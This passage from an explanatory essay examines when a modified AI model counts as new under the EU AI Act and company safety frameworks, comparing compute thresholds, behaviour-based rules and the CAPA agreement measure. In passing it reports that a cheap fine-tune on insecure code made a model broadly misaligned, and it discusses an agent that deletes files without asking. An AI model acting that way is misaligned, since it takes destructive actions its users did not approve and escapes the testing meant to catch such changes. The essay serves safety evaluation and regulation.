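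People can also change a system through its settings. In another of the paper's examples, a personnel department lowers the score job applicants need to be shortlisted. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues correctly note that better prompts, added tools and software that structures a model's reasoning don't directly modify the underlying model. Their study leaves open how far regulators should take such additions into account. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that an agent with new tools needs no new safety tests.

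Old test results still apply when a change can't affect what the tests measured. If developers move a model to different computer chips and every output stays identical, they don't need to repeat tests of what the model writes. They should first confirm that the checkpoint is the same, because a vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

### When does a changed model count as new?

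The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model therefore needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new one.

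In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It suggests testing whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

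The one-third test still appears to be current. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date, and CERRE cited that version in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, gives dates in April and July 2026. This is probably a mistake, since one of those dates is also 18 July.

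Compute measures how much calculation went into training, not any of the three kinds of closeness. The same amount can move the weights a little or a lot, depending on the learning rate and the data. Large changes in behaviour can also take very little compute. Suppose the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so a company that trains all the weights would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code. At 500 tokens each, that would be 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

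Some modifications need no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision and which they count as using no compute. They also note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. A compute threshold is therefore likely to be especially poor at detecting removals, such as the loss of an agent's habit of asking before it deletes a file.

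Whether the European Commission counts a model as the same after further training also depends on who does it. Any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the same work would make another company the provider of a new model. This classification concerns legal responsibility and doesn't imply that the model is still safe. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle.

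### The case for a measurable stand-in

Regulators have good reasons to use compute anyway. The European Commission notes that compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data into one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so they can work out their duties before it starts. The threshold for modifications is a fraction of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Companies that modify large models would therefore cross a fixed threshold more easily.

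Testing behaviour directly takes more work, and somebody must first choose the tests. The burden on small companies was also a concern. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't take on every duty for a small modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold exempts most fine-tuning. Even a company that crosses it has to document only its own modification.

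These are good arguments for using compute to decide who must produce documentation, but much weaker ones for skipping safety tests. The Commission expects that a modification above the threshold will change a model significantly, but it doesn't follow that one below it won't. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy, says that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and leaves room to change its approach. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

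### Rules based on behaviour and use

The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Before these systems go on sale, they need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

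This rule is mainly about behaviour and the conditions of use. A company can trigger it without changing any weights, for instance by using a recruitment tool to decide on promotions. Retraining within limits that the original assessment anticipated need not trigger it. But applying the rule requires an assessed system to compare against, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. CERRE also finds it unclear who is responsible if an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

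Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour directly. Besides ability scores, they consider comparing two models' answers to individual questions with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A is the average probability that the two models give the same answer. A₀ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are right equally often. The result is 1 if both models always choose the same answer with certainty, and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

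CAPA is a poor way to detect the file-cleaning agent's change. Each agent deletes with a fixed probability, so one agent's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If we treat archiving as the right answer to every question, their agreement is 0.9989, exactly the level expected by chance, and CAPA is 0. But CAPA is also 0 if we compare the original agent with a perfect copy of itself. CAPA would be more informative on questions whose answers vary, but it would still give little weight to an action that both agents rarely take.

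| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Which notion it tracks | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third test for general-purpose models | Compute used for the modification | None directly | A cheap fine-tune that makes a model broadly misaligned |
| Substantial modification of a high-risk system | Compliance and intended purpose | Behaviour and conditions of use | Small updates that add up, if nobody checks the total |
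| Difference in ability scores | Performance on broad sets of tasks | Behaviour | A greater tendency to take harmful actions |
| CAPA | Agreement on individual questions | Behaviour | A rare action that becomes ten times as likely |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability scores to CAPA because general-purpose models perform many kinds of tasks. They propose testing stand-ins for these scores that are easier to measure. Researchers would modify several models to different degrees with one method, such as quantisation, and measure how much the scores change. If a property of the modification, such as the number of bits per weight, reliably predicted the change in scores, regulators could set a threshold for it. The study doesn't recommend a threshold, because deciding how much change is too much is a policy question.

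AI companies have also used compute to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the figures illustrate the approach rather than current commitments.

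These triggers don't measure closeness in weights, behaviour or world state either. But the time limits have an advantage over a threshold applied to each modification separately, because they require new tests after many small improvements, even if each was too small to prompt a test by itself.
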